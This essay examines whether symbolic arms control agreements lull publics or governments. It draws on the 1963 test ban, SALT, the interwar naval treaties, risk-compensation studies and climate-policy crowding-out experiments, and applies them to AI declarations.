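# False assurance from symbolic arms control agreements

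## What critics mean when they say an agreement lulls

In July 1963, after 12 days of talks in Moscow, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They left out underground tests, which removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet leadership, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Limited Test Ban Treaty ended fallout from the superpowers' open-air tests, but both kept testing underground and improving their weapons. The treaty has been a standard example ever since for people who think modest arms agreements can do harm.

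Critics who say an agreement lulls mean, roughly, that a minor accord persuades the public that a danger has passed, while it takes the place of serious restraint or uses up the goodwill that serious restraint would need. They have said this of treaties on warships, missiles and germ weapons, and more recently of international statements on artificial intelligence. These critics often agree on little else, since some want more weapons than the accord's supporters do and others want far fewer.

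### Terms

Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines arms control as any agreement by which states limit or regulate the military strength they have or could build. The definition is deliberately broad and includes informal and even one-sided steps, although during the Cold War much of the public came to expect a formal treaty, inspections and some way of punishing cheats. Arms control differs from disarmament, which aims to reduce the number of weapons. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, two of the strategists who developed the theory around 1960, wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive if it came, and less expensive to prepare for, so an agreement could meet their aims without eliminating any weapons.

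A symbolic agreement is an accord whose direct effect on weapons or conduct is small compared with the attention it receives. This definition does not depend on legal form, so it can include a ratified treaty and exclude an informal bargain. A declaratory commitment is a public statement of intent or principle with no legal force and usually no means of checking it. A binding rule is a legal duty that specifies who must follow it and the consequence for breaking it. Verification is how parties check that others are keeping an agreement, using means such as satellites, seismometers and inspectors at factory gates.

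The political scientist Murray Edelman used the regulation of American business to explain why a group might settle for a symbol. *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (Edelman, 1960) separates a group's interest in resources from its interest in symbols that suggest somebody has dealt with a threat. A group may go quiet because it has received the symbols, even if it has not received the resources. Edelman also pointed out that an observer can see that a group has gone quiet but cannot see apathy, which is a state of mind.

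### Four claims in one

The complaint that an agreement "lulls" usually bundles together four claims. Each can be true while the others are false.

Substitution means that governments adopt a weak measure in place of a stronger one they would otherwise have adopted. This is mainly a claim about leaders. *SALT Pros & Cons for Doves*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 1979 when the second agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) was close to being signed, said that many supporters of disarmament privately thought the treaty largely a sham. The treaty limited the two sides mostly in directions they had little intention of going, so their leaders could claim progress without a fight with the military. The Federation compared the superpowers to alcoholics who agree that a few more drinks on each side will not hurt, and so get both the illusion of quitting and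 the drinks. In the debate over AI declarations, the philosopher Luciano Floridi separates non-binding texts that lead towards binding rules from those that replace them.

Displacement means that the restricted activity moves into a form the agreement does not restrict. It can happen without any deception or any mistake by the public. In a speech on 3 August 1972, printed in the Congressional Record (1972), Senator Edmund Muskie complained that past agreements had often "simply accelerated the arms race in areas not covered". He had in mind the first SALT accords, then before the Senate, and a military procurement bill that continued the build-up of offensive weapons. He voted for the accord even though he saw the displacement.

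A treaty also uses up political capital, the limited goodwill, time and votes that a leader has for getting measures adopted. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) models how an American president uses it on a treaty. In the model, a politician's satisfaction is (1 − m) + g × m/(m + f), where m is the share of national resources that goes to the military at home, f is the rival's share, and g is how much the politician values international influence over consumption. A hawk has a high g. If both countries spend a tenth of their resources on arms, any politician with g below 0.4 would gain from a small cut even if the rival made none. Senators have reason to doubt such a president's support for a treaty, because he might recommend it whether or not the other side could be trusted, and most of them know less about the other side than he does.

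A president can reassure doubters with an endorsement from a hawkish specialist in Congress, who would not vouch for a dangerous deal. The president can secure it through concessions elsewhere, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. If the specialist is hawkish enough, the endorsement remains believable even when everyone knows about the concessions. Barack Obama won ratification of the New START treaty by agreeing to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal. Jimmy Carter came close to a similar bargain over SALT II before a run of international crises made the required concessions too large. Richard Nixon and George W. Bush got their treaties through without such trouble. Perkovich (2024), in *No Losers*, describes the same trade more broadly: the military usually wants money for other weapons in return for its support, and weapons that began as bargaining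 chips gain supporters who do not want to give them up.

False assurance is the belief that a danger has fallen by more than it has. A lulling effect, in the strict sense, is a fall in vigilance, spending or protest that this belief causes. If the danger has shrunk and people relax to match, they have not been lulled. Cheaper defence was one of the things Schelling and Halperin wanted from arms control.

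The claims can also conflict. If a president wins support for a treaty by agreeing to new weapons, total military effort may hold steady or even rise. In that case the treaty has not made the armed forces less vigilant, though it may still have led protesters to stop demonstrating.

### Two camps with one complaint

The hawkish version of this criticism is decades old and well documented. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center and a lifelong advocate of arms control, collected many examples in Arms Control Wonk's *Lulling and Stifling* (2014). At the Senate hearings on the test ban, Lewis Strauss, formerly of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a pact hailed as peace too often proves "a first step on the path to disaster". The strategist Robert Strausz-Hupé objected less to the treaty's terms than to "the psychological atmosphere which it has generated". General Maxwell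 Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, supported ratification but reported that the Chiefs feared "a euphoria in the West which will eventually reduce our vigilance". Two decades later, when Ronald Reagan was considering cuts in strategic arms, the editor Norman Podhoretz predicted "cutbacks by the democratic side and increases on the totalitarian side", as with the naval treaties between the wars.

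Podhoretz's line makes explicit an assumption on which the hawkish argument depends, that an agreement softens a democracy, where voters and legislators set the budget, more than it softens a dictatorship. If both sides relaxed equally, there would be less to fear.

Not everything in Krepon's collection is about lulling. The physicist Edward Teller told the Senate that allies might sign the test ban while "fully realizing now or later" that it made American help harder to give. Allies who fully realise this are not falsely assured. Teller objected to what the treaty would prevent the United States from doing, and his objection does not depend on any theory about public mood.

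Krepon regards all of these warnings as false alarms, and some of the predictions did fail. Strausz-Hupé said that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty would nail down the lid on NATO's coffin, but NATO still exists. Krepon also quotes Henry Kissinger's reply when he briefed Congress on the first SALT accords. Kissinger said the deepest question was not whether Americans could trust the Soviets but "whether we can trust ourselves". He argued that if national survival required a weapons programme, the country ought to be able to pay for it without keeping up tension to justify it. This is a good answer to the claim that euphoria should block a treaty, but it does not rebut the claim that euphoria will occur.

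Some supporters of the test ban shared the worry. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who presented it to the Senate, told the same hearings that everyone should be concerned "lest we be lulled into a false sense of security" and cut the military budget. The left-wing journalist I. F. Stone quoted the exchange in a May 1970 essay for The New York Review of Books to make the opposite complaint.

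Stone thought the treaty had weakened the disarmament movement. The campaign against testing had succeeded because radioactive strontium from the tests was turning up in milk, and a threat to their own children moved people more than the prospect of universal destruction did. Once atmospheric testing stopped, support "evaporated rapidly", while the arms race "merely moved underground". Stone had been hopeful himself. The historian Boyer (1984) recalls in *From Activism to Apathy* that Stone wrote in September 1963 that peace had broken out. Boyer also quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who said in 1975 that the treaty might have been an "ecological blessing" but was "an arms-control disaster".

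Hawks expect defence effort to fall after an accord, while disarmers expect protest and the pressure for deeper cuts to fall. The effect hawks predict should appear in budgets, force levels and weapons research. The effect disarmers predict should appear in the membership of campaign groups, opinion polls and what legislators feel obliged to promise. Both effects, or neither, could follow the same treaty. If spending rose while protest marches stopped, that would support the disarmers' claim but not the hawks'.

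### The missing comparison

Almost all the evidence on either side consists of comparisons between the years before and after a treaty came into force. Spending went up afterward, for example, or a movement shrank. To tell whether the treaty caused the change, we would have to know what would have happened in the same years without it, and nobody can observe that.

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) asked why states keep most of the treaties they sign. They describe a school-board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and in a district that made no cuts. She is delighted to find that the orchestras make about equally few mistakes, but those with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier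 pieces. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and a treaty that requires little is easy to keep.

Their remedy is to measure a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Since nobody can observe that alternative, they suggest approximating it with either the position on the day of signature or a projection of the earlier trend. These can give very different answers. A country might have 1,000 missiles, add 100 a year, and sign a five-year treaty capping it at 1,300. The treaty would permit 300 more missiles than the country had at signature, but 200 fewer than the 1,500 it would have reached on trend. If the country had privately planned to stop at 1,200, the cap would not change how many missiles it built.

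The argument over SALT II centered on whether the treaty prevented any buildup. The Federation of American Scientists presented it as an imaginary dialogue between "Ratify", an aide in the Carter administration, and "Try Harder", a hard-nosed disarmer. Try Harder says that the treaty limits nothing anyone would have bought. Ratify replies that, according to intelligence estimates, the Soviet Union would have built hundreds more land-based missiles without it. Try Harder doubts this, because the Soviets already had enough missiles for any purpose and would have feared provoking an American response. Neither can prove the claim, because no one can observe what the Soviets would have built if the talks had failed.

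Hawks who cite a falling defence budget as evidence of lulling would also have to show that it fell below where it would otherwise have gone, that a mistaken belief about the treaty caused the difference, and that the adversary did not relax to the same degree. An agreement may also have a stimulating effect, prompting more arms spending or more vigilance. General Curtis LeMay, one of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban would probably increase the military budget. The Chiefs had demanded safeguards, meaning unilateral military programmes promised at home in return for support of a treaty, and these included a vigorous series of underground tests. Krepon's talk of false alarms is therefore a little too quick. If the fear of euphoria produced the programmes that kept spending up, steady spending afterwards does not prove the fear groundless, because the warning may have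 worked. But a hawk who argues this way has to accept that safeguards can prevent lulling, and that the risk of lulling is therefore a reason to attach conditions to a treaty rather than to reject it.

The disarmers have more to prove. They must show that the accord caused the protest to fade, that the protest would otherwise have lasted, and that lasting protest would have won something better. On the first point, Boyer treats the appearance of progress as one explanation among several for public indifference after 1963. Others include the disappearance of visible tests, enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power, and a nuclear strategy so technical that ordinary citizens gave up following it. He also grants that some of the relief was reasonable, since superpower relations had improved and war looked less likely. Parents who had worried mainly about strontium in milk were largely right to feel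 relieved.

Stone's own essay weakens his case that protest would have won more. He doubted that public opinion alone had produced even the limited treaty, and gave much of the credit to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and the political desperation of the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. If a worldwide movement at its peak could not win a partial ban by itself, it is hard to be confident that it would have won a complete one a few years later. Stone could answer that Khrushchev was ready for wider talks and Washington never pursued them. But that would place the blame on a president who did not want more, rather than on a complacent public, and so would describe something closer to substitution than to lulling.

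### The standard reply

Defenders of small accords usually say that the alternative was no agreement at all. A treaty that bans some tests does not take the place of a complete ban if no complete ban was available, and it may do good in the meantime. Even the National Security Archive, which describes the 1963 treaty as a sign of "a deeper failure" to negotiate a comprehensive ban, calls it a significant success for public health.

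Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, adds that critics hold agreements to a standard they do not apply to deterrence or military planning, which are also imperfect. He argues that good agreements do not depend on trust, because their verification provisions assume that the other side may cheat. He concedes that the first SALT agreement limited missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so warheads multiplied. The later START treaties addressed that gap by assigning a number of warheads to each launcher. His argument about verification is strong where verification exists, but it does not defend declaratory commitments, which usually have none.

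Much depends on whether a limited agreement leads to another step. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that people who want disarmament often accept limited measures as part of a longer programme, while those who mainly want a stable military balance tend to see partial measures as missed opportunities. John F. Kennedy promoted the test ban as "an important first step", and the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that he also told Americans it would not end conflict or abolish arms. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* argues that he was right about the first step, since the treaty showed that arms control was feasible and a series of larger treaties followed. The article also acknowledges that popular pressure declined once fallout was no longer a major worry.

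The fact that later treaties followed the test ban doesn't show that the ban led to them. Without it, they might have come sooner or never. This before-and-after evidence is as weak for defenders as it is for critics. Historians can't observe what would have happened if the treaty had not been signed in 1963, but psychologists can at least tell one group of people about a weak measure, tell another group nothing, and compare the two groups' support for a strong one.

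## Experiments on whether a weak measure weakens support for a strong one

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether a weak arms treaty weakens support for a strong one. Researchers have run similar experiments on climate policy and on voluntary action by companies, and earlier research looked at whether people drive less carefully in safer cars. The driving studies are relevant to the hawks' fear, while the climate studies are closer to the disarmers' fear.

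### Safer cars and less careful drivers

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several car safety features compulsory. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of their effects. The result he was most confident of, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Peltzman thought that better-protected drivers took more risks. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, summarises his claim as saying that extra deaths among people outside the car cancelled out the lives saved inside it. A longer version of the study from the same year, *Regulation of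 Automobile Safety* (Peltzman 1975), is more cautious and finds the evidence "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

Risk compensation means taking more risk because one feels better protected. In a lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described it as "using up" the added safety. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver with theft insurance stops locking the car. Some writers treat the terms as synonyms, as in the medical article *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*. The behavior of Peltzman's drivers is risk compensation, because the rules changed the driver's own protection. It is easily confused with moral hazard because pedestrians bore some of the harm from the faster driving, but they had faced that danger before the rules as well.

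The distinction between risk compensation and moral hazard matters for arms agreements because the remedies differ. A government that neglects its air defences because it believes a treaty has removed the threat is compensating, and it might stop if it learned how little the treaty had done. An ally that neglects them because it expects the United States to protect it is a case of moral hazard. That ally may already understand the danger, in which case better information will not help. Risk compensation does not always involve a mistake, either. A driver with better brakes who follows the next car a little more closely may have judged the brakes correctly.

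### How much of the benefit people use up

Whether a measure backfires depends on how much of its benefit the change in behaviour cancels:

net benefit = direct benefit × (1 − offset share)

The direct benefit is what the measure would achieve if people's behavior did not change. The offset share is the fraction of that benefit lost because their behavior does change. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, uses the same equation with a feedback parameter equal to minus the offset share. Suppose engineers expect a new guardrail to cut deaths by 10 percent. With an offset share of 0.4, deaths fall by 6 percent. With a share of 1 they do not change, and with a share of 1.5 they rise by 5 percent. An accord therefore backfires only when the offset share exceeds 1. A critic who shows that people relaxed after a treaty has shown only that the share is above zero.

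The share can also be negative. Evans suggests that fastening a seat belt may remind a driver that crashes happen and so make the driver more careful, which would be the road-safety equivalent of a stimulating effect.

Evans collected cases from across this range. In one experiment, drivers had to decide when it was too late to cross in front of an oncoming car. Faster acceleration gave them an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting shorter gaps, an offset share of 0.74. Researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes and found no overall difference in the number of crashes, so by that measure the offset was complete. But the additional crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm.

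Over five years, drivers hit 177 pedestrians in 400 painted crosswalks and 31 in 400 unmarked ones. More people used the painted crosswalks, but even after allowing for that, a pedestrian there was about twice as likely to be hit. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel secure although approaching drivers were no more careful.

Later studies of auto safety regulation, Peltzman's subject, mostly found offset shares well below 1. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting, but the direct effects of the safety devices appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that belts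 saved significantly fewer lives than the federal safety agency estimated, but found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers compensate. A 2023 replication, recorded in FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found that the stricter type of belt law was associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

Critics raised the same worry during Covid-19, warning that face masks would give a false sense of security. Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) tested this on more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris in *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*. An experimenter, masked or unmasked, stopped people from one metre away and asked for directions, while a colleague recorded how close they came. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 centimetres closer to a masked experimenter. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, the distance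 shrank by 12 to 18 percent. Participants whose estimate of the risk did not change with the mask showed no clear change in distance, which fits the idea that a belief about safety drives the behaviour. Even when the team assumed an extreme response and a mask that only halved the risk of infection, standing closer never cancelled the mask's protection.

This is fairly encouraging for defenders of small accords, but the comparison with seat belts and masks is limited. Those protect even a careless user, whereas a declaratory commitment protects a country only if other countries keep their word, much as road markings protect a pedestrian only if drivers respect them. A symbolic agreement also has, by definition, a small direct benefit, so even a modest fall in vigilance could push its offset share above 1.

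### Green defaults and the carbon tax

The experiments closest to the disarmers' complaint are about climate policy. Behavioural economists had long promoted nudges, which are cheap interventions that steer people without forbidding anything. Some worried that nudges would displace stronger policies. In 2017 Richard Thaler, the economist most associated with nudging, observed that the only source anyone cited for this worry was a newspaper opinion piece. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein say in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* (2019) that this lack of evidence prompted them to run six experiments.

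The nudge required electricity companies to enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default, with the freedom to opt out. The strong measure was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Participants imagined themselves as policymakers. Some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the default, both or neither. In later experiments everyone decided on both policies, and the researchers varied which came first. The table gives the share who supported the tax.

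| Experiment | Participants | Tax alone, or tax first | Default also available, or default first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's costs | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Costs stressed, green energy default | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Costs stressed, retirement savings default | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of decisions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% |
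| Order varied, policy school alumni | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Support for the tax fell even though participants could have both the tax and the default. The drops of about 8 points in the two repeats were not statistically significant individually, so the effect is less consistent than the first test suggested. The pooled effect across the environmental experiments is about 0.3 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call small to moderate.

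The retirement savings default did not change support for the carbon tax, which rules out the explanation that people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. The same default did reduce support for expanding Social Security, the American state pension, from 59 to 41 percent. A weak measure therefore seems to compete with a strong measure aimed at the same problem. Deciding on the tax first, however, did not reduce support for the default.

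The alumni were no more resistant to the effect than the general public. This result matters more for treaties than the other results, because the alumni had graduated from a public policy school and over half had held jobs that influenced policy.

In the last experiment, with 757 participants, Hagmann and colleagues tried to remove the effect. Support for the tax was 70 percent among people who considered it first and 60 percent among those who considered the default first. It was 72 percent in a third group, who also considered the default first but were told that it would have only a small effect on total emissions. Telling people that the tax revenue could be used to lower other taxes worked about equally well, with 73 percent in favour. Neither message significantly reduced support for the default. The 10-point gap between the first two groups was only borderline significant, but the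 evidence that the messages raised support from 60 percent was stronger.

False assurance seems to explain only part of this result. Participants in most of the experiments rated the default at least as effective as the tax, which is wrong by a wide margin, and their support for the tax recovered once they had the facts. But the default also reduced support among people who knew that the tax was more effective. They may mainly have welcomed an excuse to avoid something expensive. Some of the public may welcome symbolic agreements for the same reason, although critics of these agreements tend to assume that the public has been fooled.

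### Failed and successful repeats

*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) tested the effect of steps people had already taken, rather than of a policy on offer. Its survey experiments had more than 14,000 participants in Japan, where many households had cut their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Some participants, chosen at random, first reported the energy-saving steps they had taken. They were then less likely than the others to support a higher tax on carbon emissions, and the effect was larger among those who had taken more steps. Reporting the steps seems to have made people see individual action as more important relative to regulation, and energy and the environment as less pressing. This resembles I. F. Stone's account of how the campaign against nuclear testing faded.

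Landcare Research's *Crowding out* reports a similar result from a study of 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand. Some of them read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. This lowered their support for climate policy in farming, and was more likely to do so than to lower their support for biodiversity policy.

Other researchers have found little crowding out. In *Moderating spillover*, Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021) asked people to reflect on their own sustainable behaviour and found that this rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Support fell only where the researchers framed the policy as costing individuals rather than industry. *Why environmentally friendly behavior can reduce support for environmentally friendly policy*, climatechange.ie's account of Werfel's work, also notes cases in which individual action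 increased support for government policy.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Recycling or turning down the heating may remind people that they care about the climate and make them want more done about it, or it may persuade them that they have done their share. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the question is put and who would pay. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. People drafting a declaration could present it the same way.

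### When companies act before the law does

Voluntary programmes by companies are closer to a diplomatic agreement than household habits are, because the party that would face the strong rule also offers the weak one. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, argue that firms can use modest self-restraint to head off stricter law. They described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, environmental activists and government officials, then measured their demand for regulation. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much tougher rules. The effects were strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

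The result for activists is surprising, because one might have expected people who campaign on the environment to recognise that a modest corporate programme was inadequate. Stone's complaint holds only if committed supporters lose interest along with casual ones. If the finding about whole industries carries over to arms control, a weak declaration signed by every major power would do more to displace a binding rule than one signed by half of them. That would be awkward for diplomats, who usually count wide membership as a strength.

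However, two studies published in 2019 found that public support for a law requiring companies to change their practices could rise when companies announced the change themselves. The effects differed with people's political orientation. People can take a company's announcement as a sign that the problem is being handled, or as evidence that the problem is real and that a law would be affordable.

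Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether AI companies' voluntary safety commitments weaken support for an AI law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on whether they kept the eight commitments that the White House secured in 2023, using 30 indicators, but it does not measure whether the commitments affected support for a law.

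In the closest experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect and lowered their support for regulation. Good news about a voluntary pledge might work differently, because these messages were about the technology itself, and people who hear that a technology does less harm have a sensible reason to want less regulation of it.

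Survey evidence is even weaker, but points in a similar direction. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people with high trust in AI may be less supportive of government intervention, while people who trust the government support both softer and stronger regulation. These findings are correlational, and the second fits poorly with the idea that support for weak rules simply replaces support for strong ones, since the same people favour both. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, respondents on average preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones, though Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology firms. So there is some public demand for binding international rules on AI, which a weak agreement could in principle reduce.

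### How large a loss would make a declaration harmful

The following figures are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose that a declaration cuts some risk by 2 percentage points and that a binding rule would cut it by 30. Suppose also that the declaration makes the rule less likely. If d is the fall in the probability of the rule, the expected loss is 30 × d points. The declaration does net harm when

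30 × d > 2, or d > 2/30 ≈ 0.067

The declaration therefore does net harm if it lowers the chance of the rule by more than about 6.7 percentage points. If the chance falls from 40 to 36 percent, the expected loss is 1.2 points, which is less than the declaration's gain of 2, so the declaration is still worth having. If the chance falls from 40 to 30 percent, the loss is 3 points. The offset share is then 3/2, or 1.5, and the offset formula gives a net benefit of 2 × (1 − 1.5) = −1 point.

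The calculation assumes that the declaration's 2 points would add to the rule's 30. If the rule would make the declaration redundant, the declaration is worth less, and a smaller drop in the rule's chances would cancel the declaration's benefit. If the rule starts with a 40 percent chance, the break-even drop is about 4.3 percentage points instead of 6.7.

The standard reply to critics is that no stronger agreement was available, and this arithmetic supports that reply if the rule was already unlikely. If the rule had only a 5 percent chance, eliminating that chance would lose 1.5 points, less than the 2 the declaration delivers. Below a starting chance of about 6.7 percent, a declaration like this one cannot do net harm by displacing the rule. If the declaration is instead a first step that raises the rule's chance by 5 percentage points, it adds another 1.5 points to its direct benefit.

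A declaration might also delay a rule without preventing it. In the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017), the possibility of corporate self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. In the illustration, if both cuts apply for as long as the measures are in force, ten years of the declaration are worth 20 point-years. Delaying the rule by eight months loses the same amount, because the rule is 15 times as effective as the declaration.

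### From survey respondents to states

The 15-point drop in the first carbon tax experiment does not show that declarations do harm, even though it exceeds the 6.7-point threshold, because the drop is in public support and the threshold is in the probability that a law will pass. About 70 percent of participants backed a carbon tax when it was the only option, yet Congress has never enacted one. The effect of a drop also depends on where it starts, since a fall from 70 to 55 percent leaves a majority in place and a fall from 61 to 43 percent does not. For a treaty that needs two-thirds of the Senate, a simple majority is not enough, and a few senators matter more than the average voter.

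The experiments are also brief. Hagmann and colleagues recruited most of their participants online for a five-minute survey that paid 50 cents, and the choices were hypothetical. Protest after 1963, by contrast, faded over years. An effect that appears within five minutes might disappear by the following week, or it might grow as politicians keep celebrating the agreement.

Cost is another reason for caution. A carbon tax raises the price of petrol and heating, and crowding out weakened or vanished when researchers made the strong policy look cheaper to individuals. A ban on a class of missile has no cost that most voters would notice, and may save them money. Rules on AI would fall mainly on companies. If people seize on weak measures to avoid paying for strong ones, they should have less reason to do so with missiles or AI. But environmental regulation also falls on companies first, and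 Malhotra and colleagues still found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for it.

The psychology of individual voters, activists and officials does seem likely to carry over to arms control. Each group has shown the effect in at least one experiment. They can take a small measure as a reason to ask for less, especially when it addresses the same problem as the stronger one and nobody tells them how small it is. This supports the disarmers more than the hawks, since none of the crowding-out experiments measured vigilance against an opponent. The driving studies come closer, but drivers don't face an adversary who could exploit their inattention.

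A more basic difference between states and survey respondents is that respondents choose from a list written by a researcher, while governments write the list themselves. A government that dislikes a binding rule may propose a declaration because it expects this to reduce pressure for the rule, much as firms may adopt modest programmes to forestall regulation. Or it may have already decided against the rule and want something to announce. In that case, no binding rule would follow the weak declaration even if the declaration had not changed anyone's mind.

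## The interwar naval treaties and the pact to outlaw war

Cold War critics of arms control often pointed to the years between the world wars, when Britain and the United States signed treaties with Japan and later had to fight it. Podhoretz's warning to Reagan about the naval treaties is one example. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was more than symbolic because it made governments scrap battleships. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, did not require them to give up any ships.

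### Fewer battleships and bigger cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning large numbers of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), though none of the three governments was eager to pay for them. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing that all three scrap existing ships as well as those under construction. The resulting treaty, which France and Italy also signed, fixed the relative size of the five battle fleets. The table includes the tonnage that the three largest navies gave up, as reported in Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

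| Country | Ratio | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Capital ships given up, built or planned (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 525,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 5 | 525,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 3 | 315,000 | 415,000 |
| France | 1.67 | 175,000 | – |
| Italy | 1.67 | 175,000 | – |

The treaty also declared a ten-year holiday in building capital ships and froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines. Hughes said it "ends, absolutely ends, the race in competition of naval armaments".

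He was wrong, because the treaty capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit how many could be built. Cruisers had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but the big navies now began building up to the cap. According to *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022), Japan meant its heavy cruisers to substitute for the battleships it could not have. Competition had shifted to what the treaty still allowed, and critics would later see the same thing when nuclear tests moved underground.

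*Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) shows, however, that American officers wanted 10,000-ton cruisers before the conference met, so the treaty did not create the demand for them. The officers had admired a British wartime design of 9,750 tons, and in 1920 an admiral presented a plan for ten 10,000-ton cruisers to the General Board, the navy's senior advisory body. Hughes then took the treaty's cruiser limits from the Board's advice. The cap therefore suited a ship the navy already wanted, although the ban on new battleships made that ship more important.

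The new cruisers also fell far short of replacing what the treaty removed. The three largest navies gave up about 1.78 million tons of capital ships, equal to 178 cruisers of the maximum size. Nobody built nearly that many, so the offset share measured by weight was well below 1. The true saving was smaller than 1.78 million tons, though, because some of the planned ships would never have been built. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, said there was "no chance" of completing Japan's programme and that he was glad of an occasion to scrap it.

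### Why the United States built so little

The hawks complain mainly that the democracies did not build all the ships the treaties allowed. During the Senate debate on naval expansion in March 1934, David Walsh of Massachusetts estimated that when the treaties expired at the end of 1936, the United States would be 102 ships short of treaty strength and Britain 64 short, counting only ships that were not over age. Japan would have every ship it was allowed. These estimates fit the hawks' argument that the two democracies relaxed while Japan did not.

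The Senate passed the bill by 65 votes to 18, and Franklin Roosevelt signed it on 27 March. The Vinson–Trammell Act authorised one aircraft carrier, 99,200 tons of destroyers and about 35,500 tons of submarines, enough to close the gap. It also allowed the president to replace other ships as they aged, but it provided no money.

In *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, the political scientist Kaufman (1990) argues that naval limitation lulled the democracies into neglecting their fleets. He says Congress hesitated to pay for new or modernised ships because it thought a later treaty might limit or scrap them. In a passage that Costlow quotes, he adds that American restraint failed to make Japan reciprocate and "may have tempted the Imperial Navy to engage in an unrestricted naval race". A Japanese government paper of September 1941 lends some support to this last claim. It warned that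 the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which was a reason to attack soon. Had the Americans started building earlier, Japan would have had less of an opportunity to do so.

There is good evidence that the prospect of another treaty discouraged building. Fanning notes that from 1922 the House of Representatives put a clause in every naval building bill inviting the president to call a new disarmament conference. Laws passed in 1929 and 1934 let the president suspend construction if the powers reached an agreement. In the House debate of 1934, William Ayres of Kansas argued that a large programme would be a disadvantage at the next conference, since the United States might have to scrap its new ships as it had after 1922.

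But Ayres was not falsely assured. A person can worry a great deal about Japan and still not want to pay for a ship that will be scrapped in three years. His argument shows how a treaty can hold down defence effort by making ships look like a bad investment, without persuading anyone that the danger has passed. Kaufman's evidence supports this effect better than it supports lulling in the strict sense.

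Other causes of weak naval building predated the treaty. By 1912 Congress had cut the yearly programme to one battleship, when the navy had been aiming for three. In 1919 the British government told its armed forces to budget on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. Hughes had concluded before the treaty that the public would not approve large arms spending. Many American businessmen supported disarmament because they hoped it would lower taxes, and according to Fanning they grew more critical of it after Congress cut taxes anyway in 1926.

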